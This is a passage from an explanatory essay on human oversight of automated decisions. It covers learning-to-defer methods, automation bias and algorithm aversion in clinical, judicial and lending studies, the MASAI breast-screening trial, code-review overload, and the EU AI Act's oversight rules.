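Here s is 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if not, γ is the penalty for asking, and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model gave the true outcome. Two neural networks train together on this loss, one to predict the outcome and the other to give the probability of passing the case on.

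The formula puts the model and the person on different scales because it measures the model by cross-entropy and the person by errors. For the second applicant, the model is wrong 20% of the time, but its average cross-entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or 0.50, while the officer's side of the formula comes to 0.35. Minimizing the loss therefore sends the second applicant to the officer, although the model is more likely to be right. A loss is *consistent* if minimizing it, with enough data and a flexible enough model, also gives the best decisions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) lists this loss's inconsistency among the limits of the early work.

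Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent loss in 2020. They treated "pass on" as one more possible answer, so a lender's model has three outputs: repay, default and pass on. The outputs q sum to 1, and in its simplest form the loss for each past case is:

−log q(true outcome) − (1 if the person was right, 0 if wrong) × log q(pass on)

If the chance of repayment is η and the officer is right with probability a, this loss is lowest when the three outputs are proportional to η, 1 − η and a. "Pass on" is then the largest output exactly when the officer is more likely to be right than the model. For the third applicant, with η at 0.6, the outputs are 0.34, 0.23 and 0.43, so the case goes to the officer. For the second, with η at 0.8, they are 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, so the model decides. This version leaves out the cost of asking, but including it wouldn't change any of the three decisions.

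Consistency describes ideal conditions, and Montreuil (2026) notes in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* that even consistent losses can lead to suboptimal solutions.

### Confidence and records

All of these rules assume that the model's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right in 95% of the cases where its confidence is 0.95. If it were right only 70% of the time on applicants like the first, the lender should send them to the officer, whose expected loss is 0.20 against the model's 0.30. But the officer would never see these applicants because the model's confidence is high, so she could not notice the problem.

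A system that passes cases to a person can misjudge how accurate that person is. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) use held-out cases to measure how often the component that chooses between the person and the model chooses wrongly. They let it answer "either" when the evidence favours neither. They report that using this uncertainty led to safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech.

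Designers need a record of a person's decisions to estimate her accuracy. Leitão and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, criticise learning to defer because it requires the person's decision on every training case. Fraud analysts typically see only the hardest few per cent of payments. If a team can review 500 payments a day, labelling 100,000 training cases would take it 200 days. Early methods for several analysts need each analyst's decision on every case, so a team of four would cover a quarter as many payments.

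Mozannar and Sontag suggested predicting the missing decisions from the recorded ones. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails if the recorded cases aren't typical, and they usually aren't, because the existing system sends analysts the payments it is least sure about. An analyst who is right on 70% of those may be right on 98% of ordinary payments, but no one can tell that from the records. The lender has the same problem with missing repayment records, and a similar remedy helps here. The system can send analysts a small random sample of payments they wouldn't normally see.

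Researchers have since reduced the amount of data needed. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes work by Tailor and colleagues that estimates how to use a new expert from a small set of that expert's past decisions. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also addresses the shortage. A 2025 method by Nguyen and colleagues alternates between estimating the missing decisions and refitting the model. These methods make better use of recorded decisions, but they can't show how an analyst would handle a kind of payment she has never been given to review.

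### Limited time

The early methods assess each case separately, so they would send every case to the best analyst. Leitão and colleagues point out that she should get only the cases on which her colleagues are most likely to fail. Suppose two analysts can each take 20 payments, and there are 20 hard and 20 easy ones. The first analyst is better at both kinds, getting 95% of the hard payments and 98% of the easy ones right, while the second gets 65% and 95%. If the first takes the hard payments, the pair get 38 of the 40 right on average. If she takes the easy ones, they average 32.6.

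A person's accuracy also depends on how many cases she gets, as in the work by Raghu and colleagues (2019) that Hilgard cites. Suppose an officer with eight hours is right 90% of the time if she gets 40 applications, or 12 minutes each, and 80% of the time if she gets 80. If the system passes her only the first 40 and the model decides the other 40, getting 34 right, the total is 36 + 34 = 70 correct decisions out of 80. If she gets all 80, the total is 64. A system that assumed she was always right 90% of the time would expect 72 correct decisions from passing on all 80, and would wrongly do so.

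Cases passed to people may also have to wait in a queue. If an analyst can handle 12 payments an hour and 10 arrive, the standard formula for random arrivals gives an average of half an hour from arrival to decision. If 11.5 arrive, it gives two hours. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore varies the penalty for passing on a case with the current backlog, and its system learns its policy from delayed feedback on only the cases it passed on. Earlier, Alves and colleagues (2024) set a workload limit for each expert but estimated the experts' error rates in advance. Montreuil adds that attackers may try to overload the experts or steer cases to the weakest of them.

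### Changing conditions

Leitão and colleagues warn that training the model and the deferral rule together makes the system brittle, because the model learns little about the cases it passes on and may be useless on them if the analysts are away. It also can't help the analysts decide those cases.

Suppose a lender's system passes 200 of every 1,000 applications to loan officers, who decide 85% of them correctly. A specialised model would get 92% of the other 800 right but only 50% of the 200, while a general model would get 90% and 70% right. With the officers at work, the specialised system makes 906 correct decisions and the general one 890. When the officers are absent and the model decides every case, the figures are 836 and 860. The specialised system is still better on average unless the officers are absent more than 40% of the time, but when they are absent it makes 24 more errors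 per 1,000 applications than the general one.

Leitão and colleagues suggest training the model first and the deferral rule afterwards. Soen and colleagues also take this two-stage approach, partly because retraining a large model is expensive. In their experiments, one trained system kept its performance as they varied the share of cases it passed on, so a lender could respond to staff shortages without retraining.

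Cases and people also change over time. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose switching between deferral policies according to how uncertain the system is about current conditions. They also designed their methods for limited human data and limited capacity, and report better results than existing methods in fraud detection. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes.

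*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system that keeps learning whom to ask as experts come and go. In one image experiment, stored human labels were divided into three groups, and each expert was simulated by drawing a label at random from one group. The system sent more images to the more suitable experts. But because the experts were simulated, they could not tire or react to knowing that a machine had passed the image on.

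### How people respond to a deferred case

Designers usually calculate a deferral system's accuracy by combining the model's answers on the cases it keeps with people's past answers on the rest. This assumes that knowing a machine has declined a case doesn't change how a person decides it. Two experiments have tested this assumption.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. Their system passed about 1% of the images on to people, which would cut a month's work from about 300 hours to three at most. They hired 198 people online and showed each one 80 images that the system had passed on. For each image, the screen showed the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both or neither.

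| What people saw | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |

The difference was statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred the images were difficult and concentrated harder, but the study didn't measure how long people took. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy on average. On images the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

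The low scores matter as much as the differences. In the original records, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of all the images. A designer who assumed the same accuracy on deferred images would expect far too much from the fallback. Some of the gap may exist because the participants had only brief training and because the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their results will hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

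*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less welcome effect in a study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and chose treatments. They first judged three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of a model's predictions, and the other saw only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers the conditions with withheld predictions.

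| | Without AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. They missed 42 out of every 100, where the usual calculation would predict 31. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions on display came to mind more easily. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral expressed no opinion, so a warning alone may not be enough.

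The effect on missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause. The clinicians judged written cases in an online survey, without the pressure of a ward. They also saw predictions for a patient's other conditions, while the fallback in the Serengeti study answered one question about each image. This may explain why the message helped in one experiment and did harm in the other. A hospital should therefore test the screen it plans to use, and count missed and unnecessary treatments separately.

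### Breast screening

The largest trials of using AI to allocate human attention come from breast screening. Many programmes have two radiologists read every scan independently, although most scans show no cancer and radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed two readers.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening (53,043) or standard double reading (52,872), according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software scored each scan for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each scan with a low or intermediate score and two read each high-risk scan, with decision support from the software. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the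 scans went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the ratio in the first row, 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and no significant increase in false positives. But screening can find more cancers by finding ones that would never have caused harm, so researchers also count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. Gommers and colleagues published the interval-cancer results in January 2026, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading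 for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates in the second row.

The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and it did, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction as a finding, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that it was not statistically significant. The gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was significant. Dividing the cancers found at screening by all the cancers in the table gives about 80% with AI and 74% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

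The MASAI trial is good evidence that software can identify the scans that need only one reader. It doesn't show that software can clear scans alone, because a radiologist read every scan. It also doesn't separate the effect of assigning scans to one or two readers from the effect of the decision support. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, suggests that support alone may account for some of the gain. Radiologists in that study already read scans singly, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that they found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without.

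A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing software as an independent reader. Radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, and scans with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). People still took part in the discussion that decided which women to call back. The review pools the three studies for completeness but advises against using the pooled result, because the studies tested different things.

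### Losing skill and attention

Radiologists in screening still see many ordinary scans, but a fallback who gets only rare and difficult cases is in a worse position. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. But operators lose skills they don't use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced at controlling it. She also cited evidence that even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a source where little happens. Operators get less practice as systems become more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

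*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites an experiment by Figalová and colleagues (2024) on a related problem in driving. They recorded drivers' brain activity on a test track and found signs of fatigue and mental underload in conditionally automated driving, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. A loan officer doesn't have to react in seconds, but she may lose her sense of what an ordinary application looks like if she sees only borderline ones.

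One remedy is to send people some routine cases as well. In the earlier example, sending the first applicant to the officer raises the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.20, so sending her ten such cases a day would add as much expected loss as one and a half extra errors. In return, the officer stays in practice and the lender gets the missing records of how she handles easy cases. Routine work doesn't include rare emergencies, so people need another way to practice for those, such as a simulator.

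Evidence that AI makes experts lose skill is still thin. The best-known study, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), covered four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

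Other changes might explain the drop in detection without AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients in the two periods were different people. The doctors may also have been more rushed in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. That could reflect a change in patients or workload, or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. The doctors were also not strictly fallbacks, since they examined every patient themselves and had software to help with about half of them. A firmer test would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure how many adenomas each group finds without it.

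## People who check the machine's decisions one by one

Unlike a fallback, a *case reviewer* sees the machine's answer and accepts, rejects or changes it. For example, a loan officer may look over each recommendation before the bank acts on it. Hilgard writes that this seems at first a natural way to ensure that a model can only improve decisions, because the officer can keep the good predictions and use her own judgement for the rest.

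For one-by-one checking to work, the reviewer has to notice the machine's errors and correct them while overturning few correct decisions. She also needs enough time to examine each decision properly and the authority to change it.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. An officer then reviews them all. She corrects 40% of the errors, or 40 decisions, but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions, or 45. The lender ends up with 895 correct decisions, five fewer than without the review, because there were nine times as many correct decisions to overturn as errors to fix.

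If the model is right on a share a of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share c of its errors and a share w of its correct decisions, she improves the total only when c(1 − a) is greater than wa. This rearranges to:

c / w > a / (1 − a)

When a is 0.9, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn an error as a correct decision. The officer in the example is only eight times as likely, which is not enough. The required ratio rises as models improve, reaching 99 when a is 0.99.

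| Model's accuracy | How many times likelier she must be to overturn an error | Most correct decisions she can overturn if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

The same officer would therefore help with one version of a model and do harm with a later one. When the model is 80% accurate, she corrects 80 wrong decisions and overturns 40 right ones. When it is 99% accurate, she corrects four and overturns about 50. In practice she may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since those that remain in a better model are probably harder to spot.

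Counting decisions treats all errors as equally costly, but they rarely are. The bank described earlier makes £1,000 on a repaid loan, loses £4,000 on a default and could earn £200 by using the money elsewhere. Stopping a loan that would have defaulted therefore saves it £4,200, and refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs it £800. If the 1,000 decisions are all approvals, the officer's 40 fixes save £168,000 and her 45 mistakes cost £36,000, a net gain of £132,000. If they are all refusals, her fixes gain £32,000 and her mistakes lose £189,000, a net loss of £157,000. A bank with these costs would want her to check only approvals, although refused applicants have the most reason to want a second look.

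### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it.

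*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

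| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product did not exist, and an error rate of 30% is high for a tool that a hospital would buy. The figures also compare ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly with no suggestion. But a reviewer's job is to catch wrong suggestions, and even the most experienced group missed more than half of them.

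Training people to evaluate AI output critically does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

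The comparison group received error-free recommendations, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. It doesn't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. Participants didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Over-reliance varies with the reviewer and the task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify independently. The second finding is a problem for case-by-case review, because the errors that reviewers can't easily check are the ones that most need another safeguard.

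### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Hilgard lists several suggested causes: people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, they want to keep control, and experts overestimate their own performance. More recent work suggests that the harder an outcome is to predict, the less people believe a machine can predict it well, so they fall back on their own guesses. Aversion is therefore most likely where mistakes are visible and the outcome is uncertain, as with loans. Automation bias is most likely where the output looks authoritative and checking it takes effort. These conditions come from separate studies, so this is a rough guide.

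The same person can show both habits within an hour. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians had 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

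That is a clear gain over working alone, though the study had no group that took a second look without the software. But a reviewer must also improve on the machine's answers. The published counts imply that the software was right on 644 of the 736 answers it gave (87.5%), so the physicians finished about five points below the software they were checking. They ended with the right answer on 31 of its 92 errors (34%) and the wrong answer on 67 of its 644 correct answers (10%). They were about 3.2 times as likely to correct an error as to reject a correct answer, but with software this accurate, that ratio would have to be 7 for them to match its accuracy.

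The questions came from existing question sets, which the language model may have seen in training. A version of the software built on the same family of models correctly answered only 62% of open-ended questions drawn from newer case reports. The two kinds of question aren't directly comparable, but at 62% accuracy the bar would be about 1.6, and these physicians would clear it.

Other trials have found that doctors with a chatbot don't outperform the chatbot. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a chatbot. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the model alone scored 16 points more than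 the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone. Written cases favour the software because somebody has already gathered and described the relevant facts, which a doctor on a ward has to find.

### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. The judge makes the decision and can disregard the score, as the argument for human review requires. Green reports evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often detain people whom the tool recommended for release. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities in pretrial detention.

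Stevenson and Doleac, whose research Green and Hilgard both cite, studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Whether that leniency is an error depends on what a sentence is for. If the only aim is to prevent crime, the judges overturned correct advice. If a court should also hold a 19-year-old less responsible than a 40-year-old, they corrected for something the score leaves out. The break-even sum depends on agreement about which decisions are right, and people disagree about that in sentencing. But no accepted purpose of sentencing explains harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score.

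Police officers have made the opposite mistake and trusted the computer too much. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a plainly wrong match. By contrast, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of its errors, possibly because they had information about each family that the tool lacked.

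### Showing the reviewer how the model works

If reviewers can't tell good advice from bad, it seems sensible to show them the reasons for the advice. Designers can use a model simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short formula, or they can attach an *explanation*, a simplified account of why a complicated model gave its answer.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. According to Hilgard, those who saw the formula were worse at spotting and correcting the model's errors, and no more willing to use its predictions when they would have helped. One suggested reason is that the extra detail overloaded them.

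According to Green, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's recommendations, even wrong ones. Other research he cites found a similar effect from explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the effect.

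An explanation can raise overall accuracy just by making people agree with the machine more often. Suppose it lowers the share of errors the loan officer catches from 40% to 25%, and the share of correct decisions she overturns from 5% to 2%. She now corrects 25 wrong decisions and overturns 18 correct ones, so the lender gains seven correct decisions instead of losing five. Researchers need to report both rates, because overall accuracy alone would make this look like a success even though the officer has become worse at finding errors.

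Citations are a more promising form of explanation because a reviewer can check them against the answer. In the dermatology study, the software answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians rating its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and 65.8% otherwise. The sources therefore helped indicate whether to trust an answer, but they were sometimes misleading.

| | A source seemed to support the software | No source seemed to |
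|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, software right: changed to the right answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, software wrong: kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the citations, and a physician who already leans towards an answer may read its sources more generously, so the table can't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. It is still a reason to test citation checks on wrong answers in particular, where the numbers were small and the losses were large. Explanations are also used as evidence about a whole model, which raises other difficulties.

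### More output than people can read

Reviewers also need time, and AI can multiply the amount of work that needs checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product.

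The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, output per developer had roughly doubled and the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
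| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and that share stayed the same while the number of pull requests tripled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but silently approved twice as many as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but the pattern suggests that reviewers could review only a fixed number of pull requests closely and gave the rest less attention.

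The company's records show no obvious harm. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. In the two weeks after a change written by AI went in, the engineer responsible was no more likely to submit a repair to the same codebase than a new feature, a rough sign that such changes did not lead to a surge in repairs. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Perhaps human reviewers had never caught many faults, or the software reviewers now caught them, or the faults have yet to appear. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and they have very different implications for a company deciding whether to hire more reviewers.

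*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some programmers who see human review as the bottleneck and others who want people accountable at every step. At the extreme, the company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code. The paper also warns that the growing volume of code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time face a similar strain.

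### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including systems that assess credit. Under *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must stay aware of automation bias and be able to override or stop the system, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

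These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces. According to the copy of the law published by DATUREX, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although legislators can lift this requirement for the police, border control and similar authorities. If each checker rejects 40% of false matches and 5% of true ones, and they judge independently, together they stop 64% of the false matches and almost 10% of the true ones. That is a good trade-off where a false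 match could put an innocent person in jail. The safeguard is weaker if both checkers see the same high-confidence result and make the same mistake.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias while paying too little attention to how a system's design and setting cause it. The trial in Pakistan supports their criticism, because the physicians showed the bias even though they had just spent 20 hours learning about AI and its faults.

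### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the machine's recommendation, and some require that oversight be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what any of these policies expect.

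Green's more serious charge is that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, despite concerns about its errors and biases, partly because judges could override it. Green thinks a tool too unreliable to use without frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned. He adds that oversight rules shift blame from the leaders who bought a system to the relatively powerless official who failed to catch its mistake.

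Some official guidance also treats frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the reviewer is rubber-stamping its decisions. This conflicts with the break-even calculation. If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, an officer who overturns 150 of them must be wrong at least 50 times. An agency that sets a target for overrides will get more of them, but the extra ones may well be wrong.

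Green proposes oversight by institutions in place of individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human check it plans works. It could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. It would also be slow, and an agency can't easily show that its reviewers are effective before it has any.

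Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) lists eight that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified. These purposes include giving reasons for a decision, treating the person concerned with dignity, providing someone who is accountable, and slowing a system down when haste is dangerous. A refused applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her out even if that person is no more accurate than the model.

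These purposes are valid, but few require someone to check every case. Accountability needs a person with the power to change the system, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a day rarely has that power. Dignity and the chance to contest a decision require someone who will listen when an applicant objects. Appeals also make the reviewer's task easier. Suppose the lender's model refuses 300 people, 50 of them wrongly. If 40 of the 50 appeal, along with 60 of those it rightly refused, errors make up 40% of the appeals, compared with 17% of all refusals. An officer with the same error rates as before would lose the bank £36,500 by reviewing every refusal, but would make it £200 by hearing only the appeals. She would probably do better, because people who appeal can bring facts that the file left out.

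Green points out that appeals rely on people who have already suffered a bad decision to object, and many will not know how or have the means. Another problem came up at AlgoSoc's workshop, where participants worked through cases from welfare and health care. Some reviewers were checking systems built on intuitions like their own, which made unfairness hard for them to see.

### Remedies and how well they have worked

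A popular suggestion is that reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. The order might matter, since the raters described earlier moved their tags towards GPT-4's once they saw its suggestions. But the dermatology physicians answered first and still gave up correct answers for wrong ones. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and both arrangements improved on conventional resources. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the job without a machine, so it suits a hospital better than a company with three times as much code to read. Its surest benefit is a record of the reviewer's own judgment, which an employer needs to work out whether she or the machine is improving the result.

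Employers can also plant errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto x-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The medical trials planted errors to measure how physicians respond to bad advice, but did not test whether regular planting keeps a reviewer alert. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and somebody has to remove any that she misses before they affect a customer.

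A third remedy is to tell reviewers where the machine tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers who sorted fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, and some worked with an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. Others had the same AI and, on ten of their 30 items, also saw a note giving its much lower accuracy on items of that type. The notes could raise accuracy both because people corrected the AI where a note warned them and because they trusted it more where there was none. The effect depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI's was wrong, which is harder if, for example, they confuse the same two similar birds.

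*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for half the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw two warnings, the model's average accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light score for each recommendation from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both warnings, the trial can't show which one helped. If the traffic-light scores did, the improvement came largely from machines checking another machine, and they may be worse at catching errors that language models share than errors that a researcher planted.

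Selective review aims to show a person the cases the model is most likely to have got wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 loans, and 60 of them are among the 200 loans on which it is least confident. The officer corrects 40% of the model's errors and overturns 5% of its correct decisions. If she reviews only those 200 loans, she corrects 24 errors and overturns seven correct decisions, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 917. If she also reviewed the other 800, she would correct 16 more errors but overturn 38 more correct decisions. The Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier used a similar principle to decide which scans needed a second radiologist.

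The lender saves most of the officer's time and gets better decisions, as long as the model's confidence predicts its errors reasonably well. No one catches the 40 errors among the confident cases, and they may fall mostly on one kind of applicant. To check for this, the lender could have an officer decide a small random sample of the confident cases without seeing the model's answer.

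## People who audit the model as a whole

A *model auditor* examines how a model behaves over many cases to find patterns that single decisions don't reveal. A loan officer who reviews applications one at a time can correct a wrong refusal, but she is unlikely to notice that the lender's model refuses women slightly more often than men with similar files, because that pattern shows up only across hundreds of decisions. Some model auditors work for the company that built the model or for a firm it hires. Others are regulators, academics or journalists, who may get no help from the company.

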